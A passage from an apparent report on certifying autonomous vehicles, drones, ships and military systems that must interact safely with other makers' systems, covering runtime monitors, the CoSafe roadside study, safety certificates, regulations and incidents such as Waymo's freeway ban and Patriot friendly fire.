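According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function must meet the assurance standard that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The complex function doesn't have to meet that standard, and can even be a commercial product whose source code the aircraft maker has never seen.

This lets a developer replace the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument depends on parts that stay the same. Without such an argument, a new software release in the earlier example needed up to 120 million new encounters.

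ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Suppose a car's recovery function succeeds 999 times in 1,000. If the recovery function has to take over from the complex function once a month, the car will have a failure about every 83 years, compared with about every 100 days if it has to take over ten times a day.

### When two monitors meet

ASTM wrote F3269 with a single monitored system in mind. The standard also allows several if they don't compete to control the same output. Two cars meet this condition because each monitor controls only its own car, but the cars may still compete for the same stretch of road.

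Two cars with monitors can block the one-lane street, just as two cars that follow the RSS rule for oncoming traffic can. If each monitor stops its car within 10 metres of an oncoming vehicle and returns control only when the gap grows, both cars stop and neither monitor ever returns control. This is one of the four possible outcomes ASTM describes for a monitored system, in which the recovery function stays in control indefinitely and keeps the system safe.

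A recovery function that reverses the car wouldn't necessarily help, because both cars might back up, return control to their normal software and meet again. ASTM warns designers about this kind of rapid switching within one system, but here it arises from the interaction of two. The standard requires an arbitrator to choose between monitors that disagree within one aircraft, but there is no arbitrator between two cars from rival companies.

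The monitors therefore create additional pairings. If each of the ten developers in the earlier example uses one monitor and fallback for all four of its software versions, there are 55 pairings of fallbacks, compared with 820 of complete systems. The fallbacks also change less often than the complete systems. But if only one car's monitor intervenes, its fallback interacts with the other car's normal software. With ten fallbacks and 40 systems, that adds 400 combinations.

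*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing monitor, ARGUS, on three driving systems in simulated traffic. All the autonomous cars in a scene ran the same driving system, and each had its own monitor. Adding the monitors reduced total collisions from 296 to 61 but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40. Deadlocks rose for all three systems, including from 1 to 16 for VAD.

### CoSafe: one monitor for the whole scene

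Wang and colleagues' alternative, CoSafe, gives the decision to a computer at the roadside. Each autonomous car sends it a processed view of its surroundings, its position, heading and speed, and the path it plans to take. The roadside unit combines these with its own sensor data and predicts where pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers will go over the next three seconds. It then checks for four hazards:

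- **Collision:** a car's planned path overlaps another road user's path at the same moment, with a margin around each.
- **Stop-signal violation:** a car is about to pass a red light or stop sign without stopping.
- **Deadlock:** stationary cars are waiting for one another in a circle.
- **Stalling:** a car stands still without a valid reason and isn't waiting for anyone.

To find deadlocks, the unit draws an arrow from each stalled car to every road user whose path conflicts with its own. It uses the path the stalled car had planned just before it stopped, because a stationary car's current plan may not show where it was heading. In the one-lane jam, the arrows from A to B and from B to A would form a loop, so the unit would flag both cars.

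CoSafe overrides only the cars it judges unsafe. If $\tau_i$ is car $i$'s own plan, $\hat\tau_i$ the roadside unit's replacement and $U$ the set of unsafe cars, the car follows

$$\tilde\tau_i = \begin{cases}\hat\tau_i & \text{if } i \in U,\\ \tau_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The unit generates several possible paths for each unsafe car, always including one in which the car brakes to a stop. It discards paths that leave the road or hit traffic the unit doesn't control, then searches the remaining paths for the best combination without conflicts. When two paths cross, the car that would reach the crossing first gets priority. The unit stores this decision so that priority doesn't keep switching between the cars.

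Choosing the cars' paths jointly matters more than the extra information. One experiment kept the roadside perception and hazard checks but let each flagged car take its own best path. This led to 82 collisions, compared with 21 with no monitor and two when the paths were chosen jointly. Having conflicting cars brake for random periods, a common way to break ties between computers, produced 26 collisions and raised the number of deadlocks from four to eight.

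### How well CoSafe worked

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight autonomous cars. The routes cover ten types of scenario involving intersections, merging and lane changes. The driving score measures how much of the route the cars complete, with a penalty for violations, and a perfect score is 100. The last row of the table shows a separate test in which cars running three of the systems shared the road.

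| Driving system | Score without CoSafe | Score with | Violations without | Violations with | Deadlocks without | Deadlocks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 71 | 92 | 34 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| UniAD | 35 | 79 | 159 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| VAD | 31 | 82 | 144 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| LMDrive | 64 | 88 | 52 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| CoDriving | 68 | 92 | 48 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CoLMDriver | 80 | 91 | 27 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Autoware | 43 | 79 | 28 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
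| TCP, LMDrive and UniAD mixed | 55 | 83 | 79 | 17 | 6 | 2 |

Across the seven systems, the driving score rose by an average of 70.03%, and violations fell by 87.80%. Much of the average gain in driving score came from the weakest systems. VAD's score rose by 165% and CoLMDriver's by 14%, and the median gain was 37%. The fall in violations is more robust, since it is still 82% without UniAD and VAD, which caused most of the violations.

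The unit also identified unsafe cars fairly accurately, with an average F3 score of 0.930 out of 1. The F3 score combines precision and recall but gives much more weight to recall. About one intervention in six was unnecessary, and about one violation in 18 occurred without a prior intervention.

The mixed test most closely resembles encounters between cars from different makers. With CoSafe, collisions fell from 51 to 9, deadlocks from 6 to 2 and stalls from 18 to 6, but the cars still completed only 52% of the routes without a violation, up from 30%. Without CoSafe, the mixed traffic had 79 violations, close to the average of 82 for the same three systems when each drove among copies of itself. Mixing the systems didn't make the traffic noticeably worse in this case, although the researchers didn't design the test to measure that and don't report results for each pairing of systems.

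### What CoSafe depends on

CoSafe can help only where a city has installed a roadside unit and the cars accept its commands. It can't override human drivers. Its safety argument also holds only if perception and prediction are accurate and cars follow their assigned paths within a known error. Each maker's cars would have to send their view of the scene in a shared format. The experiments avoided that problem by giving all seven systems the same perception software.

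CoSafe still helped when communication was imperfect. It raised TCP's score from 71 to 92 under ideal conditions, to 90 when 30% of the messages to the cars were lost, and to 83 when the messages arrived half a second late. But all of this evidence comes from one simulator, and real radio links may lose many messages in a row.

CoSafe also departs from the Simplex idea. Neural networks supply its perception, its predictions and most of its replacement paths, so the monitor and fallback are themselves complex functions. Under ASTM's approach, a developer would have to assure them to the required level or put another verified layer behind them. The braking path is simple enough to verify, but the cars can deadlock if they all fall back on braking.

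CoSafe would probably not clear the one-lane jam either. It can't order a car to reverse, so unless A or B could drive forward into a gap, it would detect the deadlock and order both cars to stay where they are. Wang and colleagues report that most of the remaining deadlocks and stalls arose when cars were already too close for any forward path to work.

### Certificates that systems exchange on meeting

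Without a roadside unit, two systems could also work out what they can safely do together. A conditional safety certificate lists what a system guarantees and what it requires of its partner, in a form that software can check when the two meet. It is an assume-guarantee contract with the final check postponed until the partner is known. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes how farm machinery could use such certificates. A baler from one maker can control the speed, steering and hydraulic valves of another maker's tractor, and there are too many combinations of machines to analyse in advance. *WP6*, a set of slides from the EMC2 research project, lists unwanted hydraulic flow as one of the hazards.

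In a simplified exchange with invented figures, the certificates might contain:

| Machine | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Cuts off unwanted hydraulic flow within 0.2 s | Both valve sensors work |
| Tractor | Stops within 2 s of a command | Brakes pass a self-test |
| Baler | Safe automatic baling on the move | Tractor cuts off flow within 0.2 s, and the slope is under 10% |
| Baler | Safe automatic stop when the bale is full | Tractor stops within 2 s of a command |

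One of the tractor's valve sensors has failed, but its brakes pass their test, so the tractor offers only the second guarantee. The baler's software compares this guarantee with its own requirements, rules out automatic baling and allows the automatic stop, leaving the driver to do the rest. If a technician replaces the sensor, the machines can repeat the check and allow full automation, as long as the ground is flat enough.

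Schneider and colleagues call conditions such as the slope "runtime evidence", because nobody can check them before the machines are in the field. Such evidence could help when two cars meet on a narrow street. Suppose the certificates of cars A and B both contain the earlier promise to reverse if the road behind is clear. If there is a van behind B but the road behind A is clear, only A can offer the promise, so A reverses. If both can offer it, they still need a tie-break, and if neither can, the exchange only shows that they are stuck.

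### Who vouches for the certificate

Schneider and colleagues want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue the certificates after a strict manual check of the safety argument. A digital signature could then prove who issued a certificate and that nobody had altered it, but not that the assessor was right. Zoox and Waymo would each be relying on an assessor that the other may have chosen and paid. A regulator could approve the assessors, but it would also have to standardise the promises, because "stops within 2 seconds" means little unless both makers measure the time from the same moment.

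The certificate must also name a software version, and lapse after an update until an assessor has checked that its guarantees still hold.

Runtime evidence is harder to verify because no assessor is present when the cars meet. Suppose two cars meet on a road too narrow for them to pass, so one must reverse. If there is a van behind one car, that car may be the only one that can detect it. A manufacturer whose cars wrongly reported that the road behind them was blocked would benefit, because they would rarely have to reverse and their passengers would arrive sooner. Regulators could discourage this by requiring cars to record what they reported and what their sensors detected.

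*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that systems should be able to evaluate each other's safety cases, not just exchange guarantees. One car could then examine the reasons behind another's guarantee. But a full safety case reveals a lot about a product's design, and Schneider and colleagues want companies to be able to omit details to protect their intellectual property.

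### Systems that check their own certification

A system can also monitor whether it still meets the conditions of its certificate. Fisher, Collins and colleagues call this self-certification in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, although they don't expect a system to recertify itself. The system has a "safety model", based on its safety case, and a "self model" of its parts and what they can currently do.

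In one example, a drone must report its status to its operator at least once a second. When its antenna is damaged, the drone updates its self-model, and a monitor finds that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The drone then looks for a safe way to continue, which may be possible if the antenna has stopped receiving but can still send. If there is no safe alternative, the drone makes an emergency landing.

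A car could store a list of the other systems and software versions its safety evidence covers, and recognise when it meets one that isn't on the list. But if it finds out only when the two cars are already facing each other, the obvious response is to stop, which may block the road. If cars broadcast their software versions over a few hundred metres, the car could find out early enough to take another street.

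### Permission that changes with the evidence

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a single yes-or-no decision with a list of permitted uses and contexts that regulators keep revising. The approach is modelled on drug approval, which often begins with limited uses under close supervision. Developers would start with mathematical models and laboratory tests, move to supervised trials that deliberately seek out difficult situations, and then operate the system under monitoring in the permitted uses and contexts. Bad results could send them back to an earlier stage. Regulators can already suspend an operating permit, but a list would let them withdraw permission for narrow streets, for example, without taking every car off the road.

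In their example, a delivery drone lands wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, and it might land on a ground robot. At first, the designer assumes that the drone is as likely to lose the connection at any step as to regain it. On that assumption, the drone completes at least about 93% of its missions without landing on the robot. Trials may then show that the two probabilities differ, and a regulator could permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15% per step. The suburbs might qualify when the city centre doesn't. If the drone can land on roofs, it can operate safely in the city whatever the quality of the connection, though it may have to wait a very long time.

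The calculation treats the robot's movements as random because the drone's designer may not have a model of the robot's software. This assumption doesn't fit every system the drone wasn't tested with. A robot that always heads for the same doorstep as the drone would get in the drone's way more often than one that moves randomly.

### How much harm to accept while learning

Bakirtzis and colleagues point out that mathematical models can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A regulator that learns from operation has to accept some failures, and the number depends on how many pairings it is learning about.

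Suppose the regulator allows every new pairing on the road and withdraws permission at the first failure. If one pairing in 20 is faulty, the 820 pairings in the earlier example will eventually cause 41 failures. When all ten developers replace a version in the same month, the 355 new pairings will add about 18 more. If withdrawal takes two days, a faulty pairing that meets 200 times a day and fails once in 100 meetings will cause about four more failures after its first.

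A regulator can make these failures less harmful by starting with low speeds, quiet hours and staff nearby who can move a stuck car. It may be acceptable to discover that two systems are incompatible through a jam on an empty street at night, but not through a fatal crash. Evidence from quiet streets only partly applies to busy ones, so some of the learning still has to happen where failures do more harm. The regulator has to decide whether to accept that risk on behalf of other road users, who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, haven't agreed to it.

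## What civil regulators and standards require

Regulators generally require an autonomous system to be safe around whatever it meets, but they rarely ask for separate evidence that it is safe around other makers' autonomous systems. Road rules mostly treat another maker's autonomous car like any other road user. Drone rules keep flights apart through shared planning, and autonomous ships follow collision rules written for human crews.

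### The UN rules for automated cars

The UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct legal effect until a country writes it into national law, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of driving law.

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation becomes law unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

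An automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. A rival's robotaxi seems to count as a road user under the proposed definition summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers "any entity making use of publicly accessible road infrastructure". The proposal separates road users who know the traffic rules from those, such as children and animals, who may not respond predictably. A robotaxi fits the first group better, but few drivers would expect the behaviour of car B in the one-lane example, which breaks no traffic rule but backs away whenever the other car moves forward.

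The regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which is the closest it comes to a rule against deadlock. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance clarifying that the rule allows normal interaction (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For example, a car may wait at a turn even if others have to adjust their speed. Two cars that block a street for five minutes go well beyond normal interaction, but each maker could argue that the other's car caused the disruption.

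Applicants show compliance mainly through a safety case, a company safety management system, and in-service monitoring, and less through fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). None of these duties specifically requires an applicant to test its system against another maker's. The jam between cars A and B would come up only if an assessor thought to ask about other makers' cars. An assessor would have good reason to ask in a city like Austin, where other makers' robotaxis are part of the traffic.

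*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". UN experts are already planning amendments, with drafts due by January 2029. Their topics, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include connectivity, remote assistance, priority vehicles and AI models that do the whole driving task, but not encounters between different makers' systems.

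Two other UN plans could help with such encounters. Japan has proposed a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself, and about 70% of people surveyed in four countries supported making automated driving visible from outside. Other automated cars could also detect the lamp, but it wouldn't show which company's software was driving. The experts also plan to work in 2027 on the exchange of information about driving scenarios, which could allow all other makers to use a jam between two makers' cars as a test case.

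### The United States, Europe and China

In the United States, carmakers declare their own compliance, and the new global regulation doesn't change that by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), once the UN forum establishes a regulation, each country should start adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on work zones, emergency responders and testing methods, among other topics, but none specifically on other automated vehicles.

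The European Commission (2022) regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer's documents to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk to other road users. The regulation's test scenarios mostly involve the car under test and one other road user, according to *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study. The study suggests adding vehicles that hide others from view or that get in the way of the manoeuvre, as the van behind car B does in the one-lane jam.

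The UK passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but hasn't brought the full authorisation scheme into force. Under the Act, a company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle behaves when driving itself. *Automated Driving Roles* lists that company's duties to provide information and the penalties it faces, but no duty to test with other companies' cars.

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves, either with a person ready to take over or without needing one inside their operating domain. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate told the UN experts the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add detail. Chinese applicants therefore start from similar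 general duties toward other road users.

### What the technical standards ask for

Makers often organise their evidence around technical standards such as ISO 34502, which sets out a method for choosing test scenarios for automated driving. It describes traffic by where the surrounding vehicles are and how they move, such as a car that cuts in ahead. Under the standard, the automated car should avoid every crash that a competent and careful driver could prevent. An applicant would produce a list of manoeuvres, a range of speeds and distances for each, and the results. This approach has the same limit as any test with a scripted partner.

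ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the design can't handle a situation. The maker sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then tries to reduce the hazardous ones, including those nobody has discovered yet. The jam between cars A and B is an undiscovered hazard of this kind until the cars meet. The standard gives each maker a reason to look for the jam but doesn't provide the other maker's car to test with.

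UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, contains long lists of topics that the maker must address or justify leaving out. The maker would write an argument about interactions with other road users and attach evidence, perhaps using IEEE 2846 to state its assumptions about how they will behave. None of these standards requires trials with competitors' systems.

### Drones: testing the planners

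Drone regulation comes closer to testing different companies' systems together, but the tests cover planning software. In the parts of European airspace called U-space, a drone operator asks a traffic-service provider to authorise each flight. Several companies can provide this service in the same airspace, and EU rules from 2021 require them to exchange information. The provider must check that a planned flight doesn't overlap another authorised flight in space and time. Between flights of equal priority, the earlier request takes precedence.

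Suppose company A's drone has permission to use a corridor 40 to 60 metres above the ground from 10:00 to 10:05. Company B asks to fly its drone across the corridor at 50 metres at 10:04. B's provider must refuse the request, but B's drone could cross at 10:06, or at 80 metres. A's request arrived first, so the two drones don't have to negotiate in the air. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for Part 108, its rule for drones flying beyond their pilot's sight, relies on similar planning.

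ASTM's F3548 standard specifies how drone traffic services share flight plans, and the open-source project InterUSS publishes automated tests for it. The test software gives conflicting plans to different companies' services and checks whether they detect the conflict. With five providers, there are only ten pairs of services to test, regardless of how many kinds of drone they handle.

The plans keep drones apart only as long as the drones follow them. If wind pushes company A's drone out of its corridor, its safety depends on how both drones react in flight, which tests of the planning services don't cover.

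### Ships: rules that rely on judgement

The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030. It has kept the existing collision regulations as the starting point, so each maker has to turn phrases written for mariners into numbers.

When two motor vessels' paths cross, one must give way and the other must normally keep its course and speed. The second vessel may manoeuvre once it "becomes apparent" that the first isn't taking appropriate action. Suppose the second vessel's software is set to treat this as apparent at 1 nautical mile, while the first vessel's software, from another maker, is set to give way at 0.9 nautical miles. Each maker could defend its choice of distance, but the second vessel would start to manoeuvre just before the first, and the two manoeuvres might conflict.

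The collision regulations require a vessel that isn't sure whether it is meeting another head-on to assume that it is. A maker can program this rule directly, but the software won't apply it if it misclassifies the encounter without registering any doubt. An applicant can document how its software interprets each rule and simulate meetings with other vessels, but the regulations themselves don't require a trial with another maker's ship.

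### What an applicant would write under the safety-case guidance

Voluntary guidance addresses the problem more directly than the road rules do. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* (2021) states that the developer should identify how interactions with other systems "may give rise to unsafe behaviour", and then manage those interactions. Both objectives apply whether the other system is autonomous or human-operated. The maker of car B would list the systems its car can meet, how each meeting could go wrong, and what prevents it.

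York also has a full, eight-stage method for building safety cases, called SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated it in July in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The maker of car B might write entries like these for the one-lane street (the figures are invented).

| SACE stage | Possible entry for car B |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Narrow streets, with oncoming cars driven by people or by any maker's software |
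| Hazardous scenarios | The oncoming car advances whenever B reverses, and a van blocks B from behind |
| Safe operating concept | B never touches the other car, and leaves the lane within 60 seconds if it can reach a gap |
| Safety requirements | B detects vehicles up to 30 metres behind it and stops reversing if they block its way to a gap |
| Operation outside the context | B recognises a situation it can't handle and stops where others can pass |
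| Verification | Results of simulated and track encounters, including some with another maker's car |

The maker must also show that its list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct. This is difficult with unseen partners, so the maker could instead define the operating context to exclude unfamiliar automated cars. SACE then requires evidence that car B recognises when it has left that context and remains sufficiently safe. As with a stored list of known partners, car B might recognise an unfamiliar car too late.

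Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to one autonomous system at a time. The developer considers interactions with other autonomous systems, but the method doesn't explicitly cover the additional implications of several systems collaborating. The makers of two cars could therefore each complete a SACE safety case without anyone writing one for how the cars behave together.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, includes a section on "interacting items" in its guidance, SCSC-153B. Developers should provide evidence that they have met each objective, though they may argue that a particular objective needs only superficial treatment. The maker of car B would therefore have to provide either evidence about other automated cars or a reason for giving them little attention. Operating only in a city with no other robotaxis might be a good reason, but it would no longer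 apply if a competitor started operating there. The club acknowledges that its objectives are based more on theory than on practice and haven't yet been proved in use.

### Control after approval

Approving a system doesn't establish that it will handle every encounter safely, so regulators also depend on reports from the road. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It has asked to reinstate this requirement for three years, in a form it says is less burdensome and more focused on "safety critical information". A jam without any contact may never appear in these reports.

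The UN rules also call for monitoring in service, which can include warning signs as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs describes European research that tested such indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The time until a collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator would have detected the one-lane jam, so a regulator that wants to know about jams has to request other data, such as how long each car blocks a lane.

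If reports reveal a serious problem, a regulator can seek a recall or restrict permission to operate. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's statement.

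The order is narrower than some headlines suggest. Waymo's service on city streets continued. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company itself decided to suspend commercial freeway rides in its other markets and kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a less reliable source, the power to impose such targeted limits comes from rules from April.

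Earlier corrections hadn't solved the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and returned to freeways later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV will consider lifting the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

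The DMV could name the company, the kind of road and the failure. That is harder when two systems fail only with each other. If Waymos and Zooxes kept blocking each other on narrow streets, barring both from those streets would restrict two services that might each cope well with human drivers. Barring only one would require deciding which was at fault. The UK's new law provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce safety failings, not to assign blame. That approach would suit these cases, but the inspectors would need recordings from both cars. *Automated Driving Roles* reports that under the UN rules, national law determines who may access that data.

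### The case for testing makers' cars together

A regulator could require every developer to supply a car or a sealed program to a shared test pool. It has reason to step in because no developer can make its rivals take part in a joint test, and because other people, such as patients waiting for an ambulance, bear much of the harm when two cars block a street.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare a failure the tests should find. If each of Austin's five developers has one current version, and each version is also tested against copies of itself, there are 15 pairings. Twenty track encounters per pairing, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours in total. If a pairing fails in half of its encounters, the tests are almost certain to reveal it. The chance is 88% if it fails in one encounter in ten, but only 18% if it fails in one in a hundred. Tests with a small pool would therefore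 find gross incompatibilities, such as two copies of car A that jam as soon as they meet.

Testers could use simulation to look for rarer failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a failure per pairing, or 45 million for all 15 pairings. Huai and colleagues needed 47 seconds per scene, and at that rate the 45 million encounters would take about 590,000 hours of computing. At an assumed $1 per hour, a full round would cost about $590,000, which large companies could easily share. Simulating realistic camera and laser images would cost more. The simulated encounters would also have to resemble real ones between these cars.

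Track tests help protect trade secrets because each developer can bring its own car without handing over the software. Rivals would see little that they couldn't see on a public street, although repeated trials might help them find weaknesses. The track operator could limit this by sending recordings of a failed encounter only to the two companies involved. A new company would also need protection from established ones, which could keep it off the road by refusing to provide a car for its tests.

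Constant updates are a more serious objection. Each new release creates five pairings to test, which takes about 17 hours on the track. With two releases a month from each developer, the track would be busy for about 167 hours a month. That is manageable, but a waiting period could delay urgent repairs. If a new release stops cars from driving into construction zones, holding it back for two weeks to check for a possible danger exposes road workers to a known one. The regulator could allow urgent repairs to be released before testing, then test them within days.

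Some regulators want fewer checks on updates. A Dutch proposal to the UN experts, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate how companies manage their AI development instead of re-approving each updated model. This would spare developers delays, but a well-managed company could still release software that makes its car and a competitor's block each other, because its own processes don't include the competitor's car.

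Approving driving systems separately from cars could reduce the number of tests. The UK has begun to explore this for the UN regulation. If ten car brands bought their software from two suppliers, each with one current version, there would be three pairings to test instead of 55. The UK warns in its paper that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

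A test pool also needs a rule about who must fix a failure. Each maker could wait for the other to pay for the change, and if both change their cars without coordinating, the jam may return. The regulator would therefore have to choose a convention and test both cars against it.

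## Military systems that must work together

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy trial off the coast of California. While officials were trying to fix its software, another autonomous boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and its report, carried by BNN Bloomberg, names the builders as rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The stalled boat appears from the video to be a Saronic Corsair and the other a BlackSea GARC, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). BlackSea has delivered more than 100 GARCs, which are high-speed boats.

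The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The only account of the cause comes from one unnamed person, whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge. That person attributed the collision to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The person gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized a support boat. Two other unnamed people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris says it stands behind its product, and the pause doesn't establish that its software caused either accident.

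If the unnamed source is right, a boat can fail before it meets another maker's boat, because its hull and driving software may come from different companies. The collision took two failures, since one boat had to stop and the other had to keep heading towards it. The second failure is more puzzling, because avoiding a stationary object is one of the simplest things a developer can test alone. The GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, and neither report establishes who or what was steering it.

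### Friendly fire in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three people died when systems on the same side failed to work together. On 22 March, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (The Register, 2004).

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the first shootdown. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria when it began to descend, and it didn't answer the IFF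 challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the battery's equipment for that mode was working. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's unit had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit might not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the airspace. The planners who wrote the return routes hadn't accounted for the Patriots' positions.

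The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, so the encounter wasn't fully autonomous, but they relied on the computer's classification, as they had been trained to. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If software wrongly flagged just one friendly sortie in 1,000, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of all Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

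The failure rate is much lower when measured per possible encounter between an aircraft and a Patriot unit. With about 60 units deployed, 41,000 sorties give about 2.5 million possible encounters. Two shootdowns would then be a rate of about one in 1.2 million, slightly better than the one-in-a-million target in the earlier examples. The true rate must have been higher, because many aircraft never came near most of the units. Still, even a very low failure rate can lead to deaths when there are enough encounters.

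More joint exercises might not have prevented the shootdowns. The encrypted IFF mode had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing the IFF, sharing more data between air defence systems, giving Patriot operators more control and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed if the aircraft stays inside it and every battery's crew knows where the corridor is.

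### Why defence testers can't just take a sample

Newer autonomous systems choose among many more actions than a Patriot did. A Department of Defense working group concluded in its *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) that testing every possible state was unachievable because of state explosion, which also limits model checking. The group said the problem gets worse when other decision-makers react to the system and when the system remembers what has happened.

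The group acknowledged that nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. Testers usually take a sample, but in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, argue that sampling also fails for autonomous systems. A random sample has to reflect how often each situation will occur in service, and for these systems that distribution is likely to be unknown, even without an enemy.

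Suppose boats from two makers fail to avoid each other in one crossing in 50 at night, but never by day. If a tenth of the trial crossings take place at night, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%. If 90% of the Navy's crossings then take place at night, the rate will be 1.8%. Testers can correct for this if they recorded the time of day, but not for a condition that nobody thought to record. Commanders also work out how to use a new system partly by seeing what it can do, so some of its uses won't have been decided when the tests take place.

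Another common method, design of experiments, uses a small number of carefully chosen tests and infers the results in between. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain that this works for a car tyre because engineers understand the physics. They know which conditions matter, there aren't too many of them, and performance mostly changes smoothly between conditions, with any sharp changes known in advance. Tate and Sparrow expect that at least one of these assumptions will usually fail for an autonomous system. For example, a boat with a learned policy might give way correctly at 10 knots and at 20 knots but not at 15.

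The argument is strong against claims that tests of outward behaviour alone can show a system is safe everywhere, but weaker against narrow claims. For example, testers can still measure how often two specific software versions fail in night crossings on a moderate sea, as long as they state those limits. Sparrow and colleagues also exempt simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which depend on only a few inputs.

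### The proposed alternatives

The Pentagon group wanted developers to write requirements that a computer can analyse, collect evidence during design, and reuse earlier test results. It also proposed monitors that constrain a system while it operates, and assurance cases, which are safety cases that can also cover security and performance. Sparrow and colleagues add tools that search for problem areas and instruments that record how the software reached a decision.

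Tate and Sparrow propose that testers try as hard as possible to prove that a system is not dependable, and trust it to the extent that they fail. This is tougher than the usual practice of doing the minimum needed to show that a system passes. But it has no clear stopping point, and a search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because its tests aren't a random sample. Searches also have blind spots, as the emergency-braking trials showed.

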